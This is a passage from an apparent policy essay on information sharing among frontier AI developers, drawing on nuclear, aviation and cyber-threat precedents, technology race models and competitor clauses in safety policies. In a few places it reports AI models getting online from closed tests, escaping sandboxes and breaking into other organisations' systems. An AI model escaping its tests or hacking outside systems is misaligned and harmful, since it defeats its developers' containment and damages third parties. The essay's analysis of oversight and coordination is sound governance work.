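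Emergency pumps started to replace the lost water. The operators then made the serious mistake of cutting back the pumps, because a gauge showed the water level rising and they thought the system had too much water. In fact, water was boiling and escaping through the valve, and the steam was pushing up the level where the gauge measured it. After about 20 minutes, the operators realised that the valve was open and blocked it off. The reactor had been running at only 9% of full power, so it didn't overheat.

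Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, which designed the reactor, recognised the risk to the company's other customers. In November 1977 one engineer, Joseph Kelly, proposed sending operators clearer instructions about the emergency pumps. In February 1978 a more senior engineer, Bert Dunn, warned that the same mistake at full power could uncover the reactor's core and damage the fuel. He wanted operators to leave the pumps on until readings showed that the water was safely below boiling point.

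Another department worried that leaving the pumps on could overfill the system and damage it. It was reasonable to check this, but nobody settled the question, and the instructions never went out. The regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had also heard about Davis-Besse. One of its inspectors, James Creswell, spent months trying to get his superiors to take the event more seriously before he met two of the commissioners on March 22, 1979.

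Six days later, the same sequence began at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which had a reactor from the same company. The plant lost its water supply, the relief valve stuck open, and the operators cut back the emergency pumps because the gauge seemed to show too much water. A control room light also misled them, because it showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. This time the reactor was near full power, the valve stayed open for more than two hours, and about half the core melted.

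A presidential commission later concluded that the accident would have been fairly minor if the operators had left the emergency pumps on. This is an unusually strong example of outside information that could have prevented an accident. Someone had described the danger and the right response in writing 13 months earlier, and the warning was relevant because the plants had such similar reactors. In terms of the five steps set out earlier, the information existed but didn't reach the people who needed it.

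Like Irregular, the testing firm that several AI developers shared, Babcock & Wilcox could learn about a problem from one customer and warn the rest. Irregular says it did so within days, whereas Babcock & Wilcox was still discussing what to do a year and a half after it got the information.

### What the nuclear industry did next

In December 1979, US nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), partly so that a warning like Dunn's would reach every plant. A plant that has an unusual event reports it to a shared network, and INPO's analysts decide whether it matters to other plants. If it does, they send all plants an account of what happened and, for the most serious problems, a list of recommended changes.

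INPO also checks how plants use this information. About every two years, it sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other utilities. The team watches people work and looks at whether the plant has carried out earlier recommendations, and INPO then rates the plant. It keeps the ratings confidential, but tells chief executives how their plants compare with others, and the industry's insurer considers the ratings when it sets premiums. A manager who ignored a warning would therefore have to explain this to the visiting experts, to the chief executive and, indirectly, to the insurer.

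US plants became much more reliable after this. According to the US Energy Information Administration, the average nuclear plant produced about 56% of its maximum output in 1980, 66% in 1990 and 88% in 2000. Emergency shutdowns also became far less common.

It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. All US nuclear utilities joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also imposed many new requirements after Three Mile Island, and plants improved their control rooms and trained operators on simulators. Output rose about twice as much in the 1990s as in the 1980s, although INPO was active throughout. In the later 1990s, deregulation and mergers gave owners new reasons to keep their plants running. Reliable operation also isn't quite the same as safety, though a plant that rarely needs an emergency shutdown is probably safer.

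The best evidence that INPO helped is that it fixed an identifiable fault. Before 1979, nobody was clearly responsible for turning one plant's incidents into instructions for other plants. INPO took on that job and checked the results. It therefore probably prevented some accidents, though we can't tell how many. It didn't always work. In 2002, workers found that acid had eaten a large hole in the steel lid of the reactor at Davis-Besse itself, years after the industry had learned about this kind of corrosion.

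### What aviation's reporting system does

The US system for confidential aviation reports also began after one airline's warning didn't reach another airline's pilots. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Washington, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach in the same way and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but TWA's crew didn't know.

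Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew have been able to report mistakes and dangerous situations to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. The reports go to NASA, which has no power to punish the people who send them. Experienced analysts read each report and may phone the sender for more detail. They then remove identifying details and add the report to a database that anyone can search. If a report reveals an urgent hazard, NASA alerts the aviation regulator or whoever else can fix it. NASA also publishes a monthly newsletter of lessons from recent reports.

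People have a personal reason to take part. If a pilot unintentionally breaks a rule and reports it within ten days, the regulator generally won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence. This protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

The system is often credited with making flying safer. CBS News reports that it has "helped make flying the safest form of travel" in the United States. According to Kelley (2025), NASA calls it "highly successful" and says it has inspired similar schemes in more than a dozen countries. Those schemes show that people in aviation value the system, but they are weaker evidence that it has reduced accidents.

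Accident rates were falling long before the reporting system existed. American Airlines had 24.8 accidents per million departures in 1957–60 and 9.1 in 1971–75, according to figures reproduced by Haunschild and Sullivan, while Pan Am's rate fell from 40.3 to 17.2. Rates mostly kept falling after 1976, but engines, navigation and training improved too, among many other things. The effect of the reports would therefore be hard to detect, and no study seems to have isolated it.

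The reports can't be used to measure safety, because people choose whether to send them. Haunschild and Sullivan note that reported incidents rose substantially after the regulator introduced computerised surveillance in 1984, which presumably changed what people reported more than what they did. A rise in reports might mean that flying has become more dangerous, or that staff trust the system more. But reports can reveal particular hazards, such as a confusing chart or two flights with similar call signs, which the people responsible can then fix. Each fix plausibly helps, although nobody can calculate the total benefit.

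US railroads could provide a better test. NASA also runs a confidential reporting system for railway workers, modelled on the aviation one, but CBS News reports that the big freight railroads have shunned it. If these railroads joined at different times, researchers could compare how accident rates changed at each one after it joined with how they changed at those that had not yet joined. Researchers would still have to account for the possibility that safer railroads are more willing to join.

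The most useful feature of this system for AI may be that it takes reports from individuals. With a confidential reporting system, one of the OpenAI employees who saw models get online from a closed test in May 2026 could have told someone outside the company. That person could then have warned the rest of the industry without naming OpenAI. But the source would be harder to hide than in aviation, where a report could come from any of thousands of airline pilots, because only a few companies could be the source of a report about a new model in a large hacking test.

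### The decline of a US cyber-threat programme

Not every sharing scheme has lasted. In 2016 the US government began Automated Indicator Sharing, under a law that also gives companies some protection from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats. Companies and government agencies use it to exchange technical signs of an attack, such as the internet address of an attacker's server. Computers can pass these on within minutes, so in theory, when one organisation is attacked, all the others can use the information to protect themselves.

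In September 2024 the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security reported that the number of indicators shared through the programme had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, and that the number of participants had fallen by more than half. The inspector general attributed much of the fall in indicators to one important federal agency, which had stopped contributing because of security concerns about moving its data into the system. The government also had no strategy for recruiting and keeping organisations that would supply information.

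The 93% fall partly reflects how unevenly members had contributed. If one contributor supplies most of the information, the total can collapse when it leaves, even if everyone else shares as much as before, so the figure doesn't mean that organisations in general had almost stopped sharing. It does show that the programme relied on too few contributors. Earlier reviews by the inspector general had found that few members contributed anything and that indicators often lacked the context needed to make them useful. With only an internet address, for example, a company knows what to block but not who is attacking or what they want.

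The programme also had little of what made INPO persuasive. It had legal protection, a technical standard and free membership, but nobody visited members to check whether they had used the information, and companies that took information without sharing any faced no penalty. Companies could also get this information from other sources, including commercial services and groups within their own industries. Some may have moved to better sources, in which case the figures overstate the loss to cyber defence.

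An AI scheme could easily become just as dependent on one or two contributors. OpenAI and Anthropic have provided most of the detailed public accounts of the 2026 breaches. If either decided publishing them was too risky, other developers would lose much of what they can now learn from, regardless of the scheme's rules.

### What carries over to AI

| | US nuclear power after 1979 | US airlines | Frontier AI developers |
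|---|---|---|---|
| Number of companies | Dozens of utilities | 310 in Haunschild and Sullivan's sample, 12 of them large | About half a dozen leading companies |
| Speed of product change | Reactors run for decades | Aircraft types fly for decades | New models every few months |
| Agreement on causes | Fairly high for known equipment faults | Official findings, though some causes remain in doubt | Explanations still changing |
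| Who investigates | INPO and the regulator | An independent government agency | The developer, sometimes with evaluators it invites |
| Competition | Little, at first | Strong | Strong |

Information is easier to share when an industry has few companies. Half a dozen security teams can know each other personally, and one phone call can reach a large part of the industry. But a small industry also has less information to share, because rare failures may happen to only one or two developers before they become serious.

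The speed of change probably matters more. Dunn's warning was still valid after 13 months because Three Mile Island had the same kind of reactor as Davis-Besse. A warning about how an AI model behaves could go out of date in that time, since Anthropic went from releasing Claude Opus 4 to testing Claude Opus 5 in less than a year and a half. But the systems around the models can change more slowly. The fault in Irregular's test environments, for example, lasted for months. So developers may learn more of lasting value from each other's mistakes with sandboxes, monitoring and suppliers than from reports on how a specific model behaved.

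Nuclear engineers could also agree fairly quickly on what had gone wrong at Davis-Besse. They could trace the water's path and identify the valve, and then argue about what to tell operators. For AI incidents, even the basic explanation can change, as it did for Anthropic's breaches, so a developer that acts on the first account may learn the wrong lesson. Haunschild and Sullivan's results suggest that developers could reduce this risk by comparing incidents with different immediate causes and looking for something they have in common. With so few incidents, developers could do this much better together than alone.

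An investigator whose job is to find the cause of failures would also help. The US National Transportation Safety Board must investigate every civil aviation accident, as Chapman (2022) told Congress on the agency's behalf. It doesn't regulate airlines, so it has less reason to defend past regulatory decisions, and it can publish findings that embarrass the airline, the manufacturer or the regulator. AI has no established equivalent, and METR and Redwood could investigate the Hugging Face breach only on OpenAI's terms.

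An investigator's independence doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow its advice. The board can't enforce its recommendations, and The Independent's *Huge number of train accidents due to regulators ignoring safety recs* reports that the federal rail regulator implemented only five of the 81 it received from the board between 2015 and 2024.

The biggest difference between the AI and nuclear industries may be competition. When US utilities founded INPO, most had a regional monopoly, so they lost few customers by helping each other. They also had a strong financial interest in each other's safety. After an accident at any plant, federal law could require every reactor owner to contribute to the compensation, and public anger could lead to stricter rules for all of them. AI developers might also all suffer if one of them caused a disaster, but after a less serious accident, a rival could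 gain the customers that the responsible developer lost.

Competition doesn't stop companies from learning from each other, since airlines and banks also compete. But airlines can't hide a crash and banks can't easily hide a collapse, so their rivals find out even if the company that failed doesn't want to share. AI developers can keep many of their failures secret, at least for a while, as Google did. Industries whose failures are public may therefore be a good guide to whether AI developers can learn from what they hear about each other, but not to how much they will hear.

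## Can knowing about rivals make a developer take more risk?

A developer that decides alone can't expect free information to leave it worse off, because it can ignore what it hears. In a race, information can leave it worse off because its rivals also react to what they learn. If two companies discover that they are almost level, each has a reason to hurry, and both may take more risk than if they hadn't known. This argument rests mainly on mathematical models of technology races, which also show when information makes a race safer.

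### A race between two teams

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score wins. The risk then depends only on the winner's safety level, s. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

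Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is how much it dislikes the rival winning. A team with an e of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with an e of 1 thinks a rival's success would be as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

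Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by D. The leader would like to take full precautions, but this would let the other team overtake it by taking fewer. If the leader's safety level is s, the other team can win with a level just below s − D. That is also the chance that its AI would then succeed, so overtaking is worth about s − D to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e) × s. It therefore stays behind as long as:

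```
(1 − e) × s  ≥  s − D,   which means   s  ≤  D / e
```

The leader chooses the highest level that doesn't tempt the other team to overtake. This is D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1.

If e is 1 and the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety level is 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. If the gap is 0.8, the chance is 20%. If the leader dislikes losing less, with e at 0.5, it would choose a safety level of 0.4 when the gap is 0.2 and take full precautions when the gap is 0.8. These figures are hypothetical, not forecasts, but they show how a leader that fully understands the danger might still take few precautions because its lead is small.

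### What the teams know about each other

Now suppose each team knows its own capability but not its rival's. Each capability is equally likely to be any value between 0 and 2, and e is 1. Each team then does best by setting its safety level to half its capability. A strong team can be careful because it will probably win anyway.

If the teams' capabilities are 1.5 and 1.3 and neither knows the other's, the stronger team chooses a safety level of 0.75 and wins, with a 25% chance of disaster. If both teams know that the gap is only 0.2, the chance of disaster rises to 80%. Knowing the gap has the opposite effect if their capabilities are 1.0 and 0.2. The stronger team would choose a safety level of 0.5 if it didn't know its rival's capability, for a 50% chance of disaster. If both teams know that the gap is 0.8, this falls to 20%.

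In the close race, the stronger team can't protect itself by declining information about its rival. If it kept its safety level at 0.75, the other team could reduce its own to 0.5 and win by 0.8 to 0.75. The proof that free information can't hurt assumes that whoever receives it can carry on as before and get the same results. The stronger team can't do that here because of what its rival knows.

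Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know nobody's capability, including their own. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Highest possible capability | Dislike of losing (e) | Teams know no capabilities | Teams know only their own | Teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
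| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0% | 5% | 12% |

Complete ignorance is never worse than the alternatives. Armstrong and colleagues call this an example of an information hazard, harm that can come from spreading true information. But a developer that tests its models already knows much about its own capability, so the last two columns are more relevant to what developers should tell each other.

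In most of these cases, knowing the rival's capability makes a disaster more likely. The exception in the table is the race where teams care less about losing and capabilities don't vary much. In that race, a team that doesn't know its rival's capability often takes large risks because its own capability is low, even though its rival may be well behind.

When capabilities vary more, teams that can't see each other's capabilities quickly become safer. The winner takes a large risk only if its own capability is low, which can happen only if the other team's is low as well, and two weak teams are rare when the range is wide. Teams that can see each other's capabilities are dangerous when the race is close, and close races also become rarer as the range widens, but more slowly.

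Going from two teams to five also raises the chance of disaster, from 42% to 67%, when capabilities go up to 2, e is 1 and all the teams can see each other's capabilities. This is because the two most capable teams are likely to be closer in capability when there are more teams. The frontier has about half a dozen leading companies.

### When the stronger team can lose

The model assumes that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop this assumption. They model two states that race to build a dangerous military technology, such as an advanced AI system, and they allow for luck. If one state's score is ahead of the other's by L, its chance of winning is:

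```
1 / (1 + exp(−m × L))
```

Here m measures how decisive the race is. If m is 1, a lead of 0.2 gives a 55% chance of winning, so a state gains little by skipping precautions. The same lead gives a 77% chance if m is 6 and a 98% chance if m is 20.

Emery-Xu and colleagues find that letting rivals see each other's capabilities makes the race safer unless the race is very decisive. In their main example, where e is 0.9 and capabilities go up to 1.44, public information makes the race more dangerous only when decisiveness (m) is above 6. As luck matters more, two states that know they are level have less reason to cut precautions, and both quickly become more careful. States that can't see each other respond more slowly, because much of the risk comes from weak states trying to make up for their lower capabilities.

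Public information may also do little harm in very decisive races. As luck disappears, the model becomes the one by Armstrong and colleagues, whose formulas give about a 49% chance of disaster with these settings whether or not information is public. With a wider range of capabilities, public information would be clearly worse. So the two papers don't really contradict each other, and their predictions for a given race depend on how much luck, enmity and capability matter in it.

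Emery-Xu and colleagues give historical examples of both effects. In the 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to build its own missiles. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had four. Accurate information might have prevented some of this. But when the Soviet Union did take the lead by launching the Sputnik satellite in October 1957, the United States prioritised its own delayed satellite project and launched a satellite four months later.

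These cases illustrate the model but hardly test it, because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them and many other things influenced both governments. The missile case also involved a false claim, whereas public information in the models is accurate. If an AI company similarly makes its next system sound more advanced than it is, rivals may cut their own testing to catch up.

### How well the models fit AI companies

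Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be more decisive when a technology builds on an existing one, because a team can then predict what extra effort will achieve. Frontier AI fits this description fairly well, since developers mostly improve on methods they already understand.

The idea of a single winner fits less well. A company that loses customers to a better model can try again with its next one, so it has less reason to take a big risk on one release. *Safety Not Guaranteed* finds that when rivals are only moderately hostile, the one behind doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that, across the industry, AI has begun to help build the next generation of AI. If this lets a small lead grow into a large one, developers will have more to lose by falling behind, and a close race will become more dangerous.

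Another difference is that companies that lose a race can also cause harm. All the leading developers train and test powerful models, and several have had models break into other organisations' systems. Emery-Xu and colleagues extend their model of the race to cover this, and find that the more the loser's precautions matter, the greater the risk. Each company then gets less of the benefit of its own care and is also exposed to the other's carelessness.

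A rival's success seems to have changed a company's attitude to risk in at least one case. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and in January 2023 The New York Times reported on a proposal, in a Google presentation, to reconsider how much risk the company would accept when releasing AI products. Google announced its own chatbot, Bard, the next month. Keeping test results confidential would not have prevented this, because anyone could use ChatGPT. Developers learn a lot about each other's capabilities from products, so a private reporting scheme can add to the danger only by revealing models that aren't yet public or abilities that ordinary users haven't noticed.

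### Why news of accidents is different

In these models, information about capabilities can do harm. Kolt and colleagues also want developers to share information about incidents and safeguards, and a small change to the two-team model suggests that sharing it would usually make a race safer.

Suppose e is 1, and both teams then learn from an incident at another company that a disaster would be twice as bad, compared with their own success, as they had thought. A rival's victory is as bad as before, which is now half as bad as a disaster, so e falls to 0.5. If the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety level rises from 0.2 to 0.4.

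In this version of the model, only the team that is behind has to learn the lesson. The leader already wants to take more precautions, but doesn't because the other team is willing to overtake it. So a report on an accident might do the most good at a company that is trying to catch up. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a similar result from researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from technology. In one situation they modelled, the leader pauses while the laggard races ahead, and this ends when the laggard comes to see a catastrophe as worse than it had thought.

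Sharing a better safeguard can also help. If a new technique halves how much precautions slow each team down, the other team has to cut its precautions twice as far to overtake. The leader can then choose a safety level of 2D/e instead of D/e. With a gap D of 0.2 and e at 1, the safety level again rises from 0.2 to 0.4. The calculation leaves out the possibility that a team could spend the time it saves on capability.

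News that a rival has weak safeguards is more dangerous. A developer learns from it that the rival may be moving faster than its talent and computers would allow if it were careful, and gains an excuse to do the same. Incident reports can mix several kinds of information. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face breach gave other developers reasons to improve their safeguards, but it also showed them how well an unreleased model could hack. This could have made a competitor hurry, though there is no public sign that it did.

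### Safety policies that refer to competitors

Several developers have written policies that let them respond to rivals. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) introduced the clause mentioned earlier, which lets OpenAI adjust its safety requirements if a rival "releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards". *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025) quotes the conditions. OpenAI would have to confirm that the risks had really changed, publicly admit the adjustment, judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective".

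OpenAI presumably means that its safeguards would be more protective than the rival's, but they could still be much weaker than its own were before. OpenAI would also judge the overall risk itself, using what it could find out about a competitor whose safeguards it might not be able to inspect.

OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced any use of this clause. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez cites the clause as a sign that companies can't be trusted to slow down by themselves. His summary, that OpenAI might have to cut corners if someone else does, describes the worry fairly but leaves out the clause's conditions. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI was rewriting the whole framework in August 2026, so the clause may change.

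Anthropic's 2024 policy had a similar provision. If another developer reached a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protections, or was about to, Anthropic might lower its own required safeguards, on the grounds that it would add little to the risk. It would then have to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate. A competitor's position matters more under the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026. Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead. This resembles the leader's behaviour in the two-team model, where a larger lead allows more precautions.

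Google DeepMind warned in its 2025 framework that its decision to adopt the measures it recommended might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It also argued that the measures would protect society only if all the relevant companies took them. If developers believe that their rivals' safeguards also depend on what others do, they will use information about those rivals whenever they make decisions about safeguards.

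The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, uses a stricter comparison. A developer can take fewer safety measures for a new model, for example by not using outside evaluators, if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a suitable reference model. The reference model's risks must be acceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests of dangerous capability and have no known differences that would make it riskier.

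Under the EU rule, a reckless competitor can't lower the standard, because its model wouldn't qualify as a reference. To use the exemption, the developer also needs detailed knowledge of the reference model. It will have that knowledge of its own earlier models but rarely of a rival's closed model, so better information about rivals could make the exemption easier to use. That would be harmless if the comparison were accurate, and could free up effort for riskier models.

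### OpenAI's release of gpt-oss

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds to what is already possible with other available models and tools. It influences what OpenAI tests for, because OpenAI tracks a risk under the framework only if it is "net new", among other criteria. It also influenced OpenAI's decision to release two models called gpt-oss in August 2025. Anyone could download and modify them, so OpenAI couldn't rely on filters or withdraw the models if something went wrong. OpenAI had postponed the release in July to do more safety tests.

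OpenAI's researchers assumed that a malicious user would retrain the larger model, so they retrained it themselves to make it as capable as they could at biology and hacking. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace et al., 2025) reports that the retrained model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below its "High" threshold in both areas. On some biology tests it did slightly better than downloadable models from other companies, such as DeepSeek, but the researchers concluded that it didn't substantially advance what such models could do. They say these findings contributed to the decision to release the original model.

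This was a fairly careful use of outside information. The rival models were public, so OpenAI could test them itself rather than trust anyone else's account. OpenAI also compared gpt-oss with a fixed threshold. Since the model stayed below that threshold even after the hostile retraining, OpenAI might well have released it if no similar model had existed.

A harder case would be a model above the threshold that was no more dangerous than a rival's. Comparing it with the rival's model would support releasing it, but the threshold would require stronger safeguards. OpenAI's competitor clause is meant for cases like this, but we can infer little from gpt-oss about how the company would decide one.

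### The case for comparing risks, and the danger of drift

When a developer assesses the risk of misuse, it makes sense to ask how much its model adds to the help criminals can already get. If a criminal can download a model that gives the same help without any restrictions, strict filters on another company's model won't stop him. They will still block some legitimate users, who may then move to the less careful company. A developer that ignored this could lose money and influence over the industry without making anyone safer.

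This reasoning is much weaker for accidents. A criminal needs only one good tool, so a second, equally good one may add little. But each company's models can escape from that company's own tests. If three developers each had an independent 10% chance of a serious accident in a year, the chance of at least one would be about 27%. A fourth developer with the same risk would raise it to 34%, so it would be wrong for that developer to claim that it added no risk because its rivals were just as dangerous.

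Even for misuse, small increases in risk can add up, because each release becomes part of the comparison for the next. Since August 2025, for example, other developers have been able to compare their models with gpt-oss. Suppose every new model is 3% more dangerous than the best one already available, and each developer decides that 3% is acceptable. After ten releases, the latest model is about 34% more dangerous than the one at the start, although nobody has approved an increase of that size.

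Competitor clauses could speed up this drift. If every company promises only to stay somewhat safer than a careless rival, the least careful company sets the baseline for all the others. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's clause drew criticism soon after it appeared. OpenAI's promise to announce any adjustment provides some protection, because outsiders could object, but the announcement could also encourage other companies to do the same.

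A developer could avoid most of the drift by comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as what was possible on a certain date, or by setting a limit on total risk that applies regardless of any comparison. Either approach would sometimes require it to hold back a model that added little risk. Whether that is worthwhile depends on whether other developers do the same, which again depends on what they know about each other.

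Mistakes about rivals make the problem worse. Emery-Xu and colleagues recall that Albert Einstein later said he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb if he had known Germany would fail to build one. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to believe the worst about its competitors' safeguards. Reliable information about rivals would therefore often favour caution in decisions under a competitor clause, because the developer couldn't use a rumour as an excuse.

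### Knowing enough to hold back together

In July 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. The letter, reproduced in thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says each company is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. If the employees are right, developers may already agree that going slower would be safer, and only need a way to be sure that others would slow down too.

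Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) made a general argument of this kind in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. They treat responsible development as a collective action problem, in which everyone could gain from more caution but each company is tempted to leave it to the others. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate if they trust each other, have more to gain together, have little to gain by cheating, and have little to lose if another company cheats. Among other things, they recommend opening more of AI development to oversight, so that companies have better grounds for trust.

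A simple calculation shows why this might work. Suppose two developers agree to hold back a certain kind of model. A developer that breaks the agreement gains 10 a month until the other finds out, then loses 60 when the agreement collapses. If cheating takes nine months to discover, it earns 90 and is worthwhile. If it takes three months, it earns only 30, and both developers do better by keeping the agreement.

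Amodei uses the same logic in his September 2026 essay. He calls embedded evaluators the key step for verifying any commitment about pace. He proposes that companies in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on how fast AI improves, although he notes that some of this is legally difficult. He later says voluntary standards will work better if permanent evaluators can verify them, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express article *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*.

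This arrangement also deals with part of the problem in the race models. An evaluator can see a company's capabilities and tell its rivals only whether it has kept to an agreement. The rivals then learn whether it is holding back, but not how far ahead it is. Evaluations will sometimes reveal more than this. METR's study of AI research at Anthropic, for example, also showed competitors how quickly the company was speeding up. They could take this as a reason to agree on limits or as a reason to hurry.

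Other proposals would have developers stop when a dangerous capability is discovered. In *Coordinated pausing*, Alaga and Schuett suggest that developers test their models for dangerous capabilities and pause certain work if a model fails. Other developers would hear of the failure and pause too, until they had adequate precautions. Competitors would thus stop in response to the same news that would make them speed up in the race models, because they had agreed to pause and could check that everyone did.

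OpenAI proposed a version of this on November 30, 2026. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds, so that careful companies wouldn't be at a commercial disadvantage. To help the industry agree on a scale, OpenAI published data on how its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, had changed. Shared limits require a shared scale, but the scale also lets competitors see how close they are to each other. If the models above are right, it would be safer to have the agreement in place before publishing much of this information.

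A leader might also have to give something up to keep a rival from racing. *The IAEA Solution* models a pact in which the trailing competitor agrees not to pursue one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without an enforcer, because both sides lose if it ends.

Restraint might spread without an agreement. Amodei describes a "race to the top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. When candidates turn down another company for Anthropic, he asks them to tell that company which practice made the difference, and he says it almost always becomes more interested in that practice. This is his own account of his company's influence, but it is plausible that developers respond to visible safeguards as well as visible capabilities.

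He also admits that the strategy works best for a company in the lead, and that leading speeds up the whole field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that a company that races ahead to set a good example makes others race as well. If the example isn't good enough, everyone may reach dangerous capabilities sooner with only slightly better safeguards. The race models support part of this objection, because making the leader more capable doesn't help much if its rivals respond by catching up.

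Some kinds of progress would be hard to verify. The New Indian Express points out that the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 covered nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground, where other countries couldn't detect them. From outside, a data centre training a new AI looks just like one answering questions. Embedded evaluators could tell the difference, but only at companies that let them in. A developer that agreed to slow down would still have to worry about any that didn't.

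Visibility did at least lead to matching promises when OpenAI followed Anthropic in agreeing to accept embedded evaluators. That promise was fairly easy to match, because neither company had to give up a model or a lead. A harder test would be for one developer to delay a model that was ready for release, let evaluators confirm the delay, and see whether its closest rival delayed one too.

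## Why might a developer have the information and still decide badly?

In the release example, the developer has so far paid for all the harm its model causes, but a real developer usually wouldn't. If criminals use a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer most of the damage, while the developer might lose some customers and face a lawsuit.

Suppose the developer bears only a fifth of the harm, so a flawed release causes it a loss of 20 and other people a loss of 80. The safeguard still costs 8. After a strong warning the chance of a flaw is 29.6%, as before, so the developer's expected loss from releasing the model without the safeguard is 29.6% of 20, or about 5.9. This is less than 8, so it releases the model without the safeguard. The expected loss to everyone, including the developer, is 29.6, almost four times what the safeguard costs. The developer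 received the warning in time and believed it, but the warning had no value because it didn't change the decision.

Someone who thinks incentives are the main constraint can argue that most developers, most of the time, have the information they need and still decide badly. If so, even if the reporting that Kolt and colleagues propose worked perfectly, developers could learn more about each other's failures for years without changing a single release.

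Better information can still help in this example. The developer adds the safeguard once the chance of a flaw passes 40%, and a second, independent warning as strong as the first would raise that chance to 77%. The developer would also act on the first warning alone if it bore 27% of the harm instead of 20%. A developer with weak incentives needs more evidence before it acts, so it matters what companies do when the evidence is strong.

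### Fukushima after the flood at Blayais

On December 27, 1999, a storm drove water over the flood defences of the Blayais nuclear plant in France. The plant lost outside power and the water disabled several safety systems, but the operators shut the reactors down safely. Other countries could read about the flood in an international incident database, set up in 1981 in response to Three Mile Island. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Report on Fukushima Daiichi NPP Precursor Events* (2014) lists Blayais as one of the five events in this database that most usefully foreshadowed the Fukushima accident.

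European countries strengthened their plants considerably after Blayais. Japanese operators knew about the flood too, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Why Fukushima Was Preventable* (2012), but the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) didn't make similar changes at its Fukushima Daiichi plant, which it had prepared for a tsunami of 5.7 metres. On March 11, 2011, a tsunami reached 14 to 15 metres above sea level across much of the site. The water disabled nearly all the backup power, and three reactors melted down.

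TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Summary & Nuclear Safety Reform Plan* (2013) explains why the company didn't act. TEPCO's reviewers had looked at why a French flood wall failed and confirmed that Japanese designs allowed for the worst tsunamis they thought conceivable, but they didn't ask what would happen if water got into a TEPCO plant anyway. The company also worried about the cost and the extra work, and feared that admitting the danger could lead to a long shutdown or the loss of its permit.

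Later warnings were more specific. The Japan Times' *NISA, Tepco knew in '06 of Fukushima tsunami threat* (2012) reports that the Japanese regulator held a study session with several utilities in 2006, where participants recognised that a 14-metre tsunami could knock out power at Fukushima. A trainee at TEPCO's headquarters worked out what waves of different heights would do to one of the reactors, and which measures would help. Nobody seriously evaluated the suggestions at the time, though the company considered some of them useful after the accident. In 2008 TEPCO calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres, but it doubted the calculation. It estimated that a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen, and a year later asked the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to review the assumptions behind the calculation. TEPCO gave the regulator the results on March 7, 2011, four days before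 the tsunami.

The Carnegie Endowment cautions that warnings like these are much easier to spot after a disaster. TEPCO had some reason to question a calculation that assumed a huge earthquake in a place with no record of one. But this was a better reason to delay an expensive sea wall than to delay waterproofing the battery rooms, because much weaker evidence would have justified the waterproofing.

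At the Tokai-2 plant, about 100 miles to the south, another company had already built a wall around its seawater pumps and made one of the two pump pits watertight. The tsunami flooded the other pit, but two of the three emergency generators still had cooling. So a company under the same regulator was able to act on the danger.

### The estimate after the first 737 MAX crash

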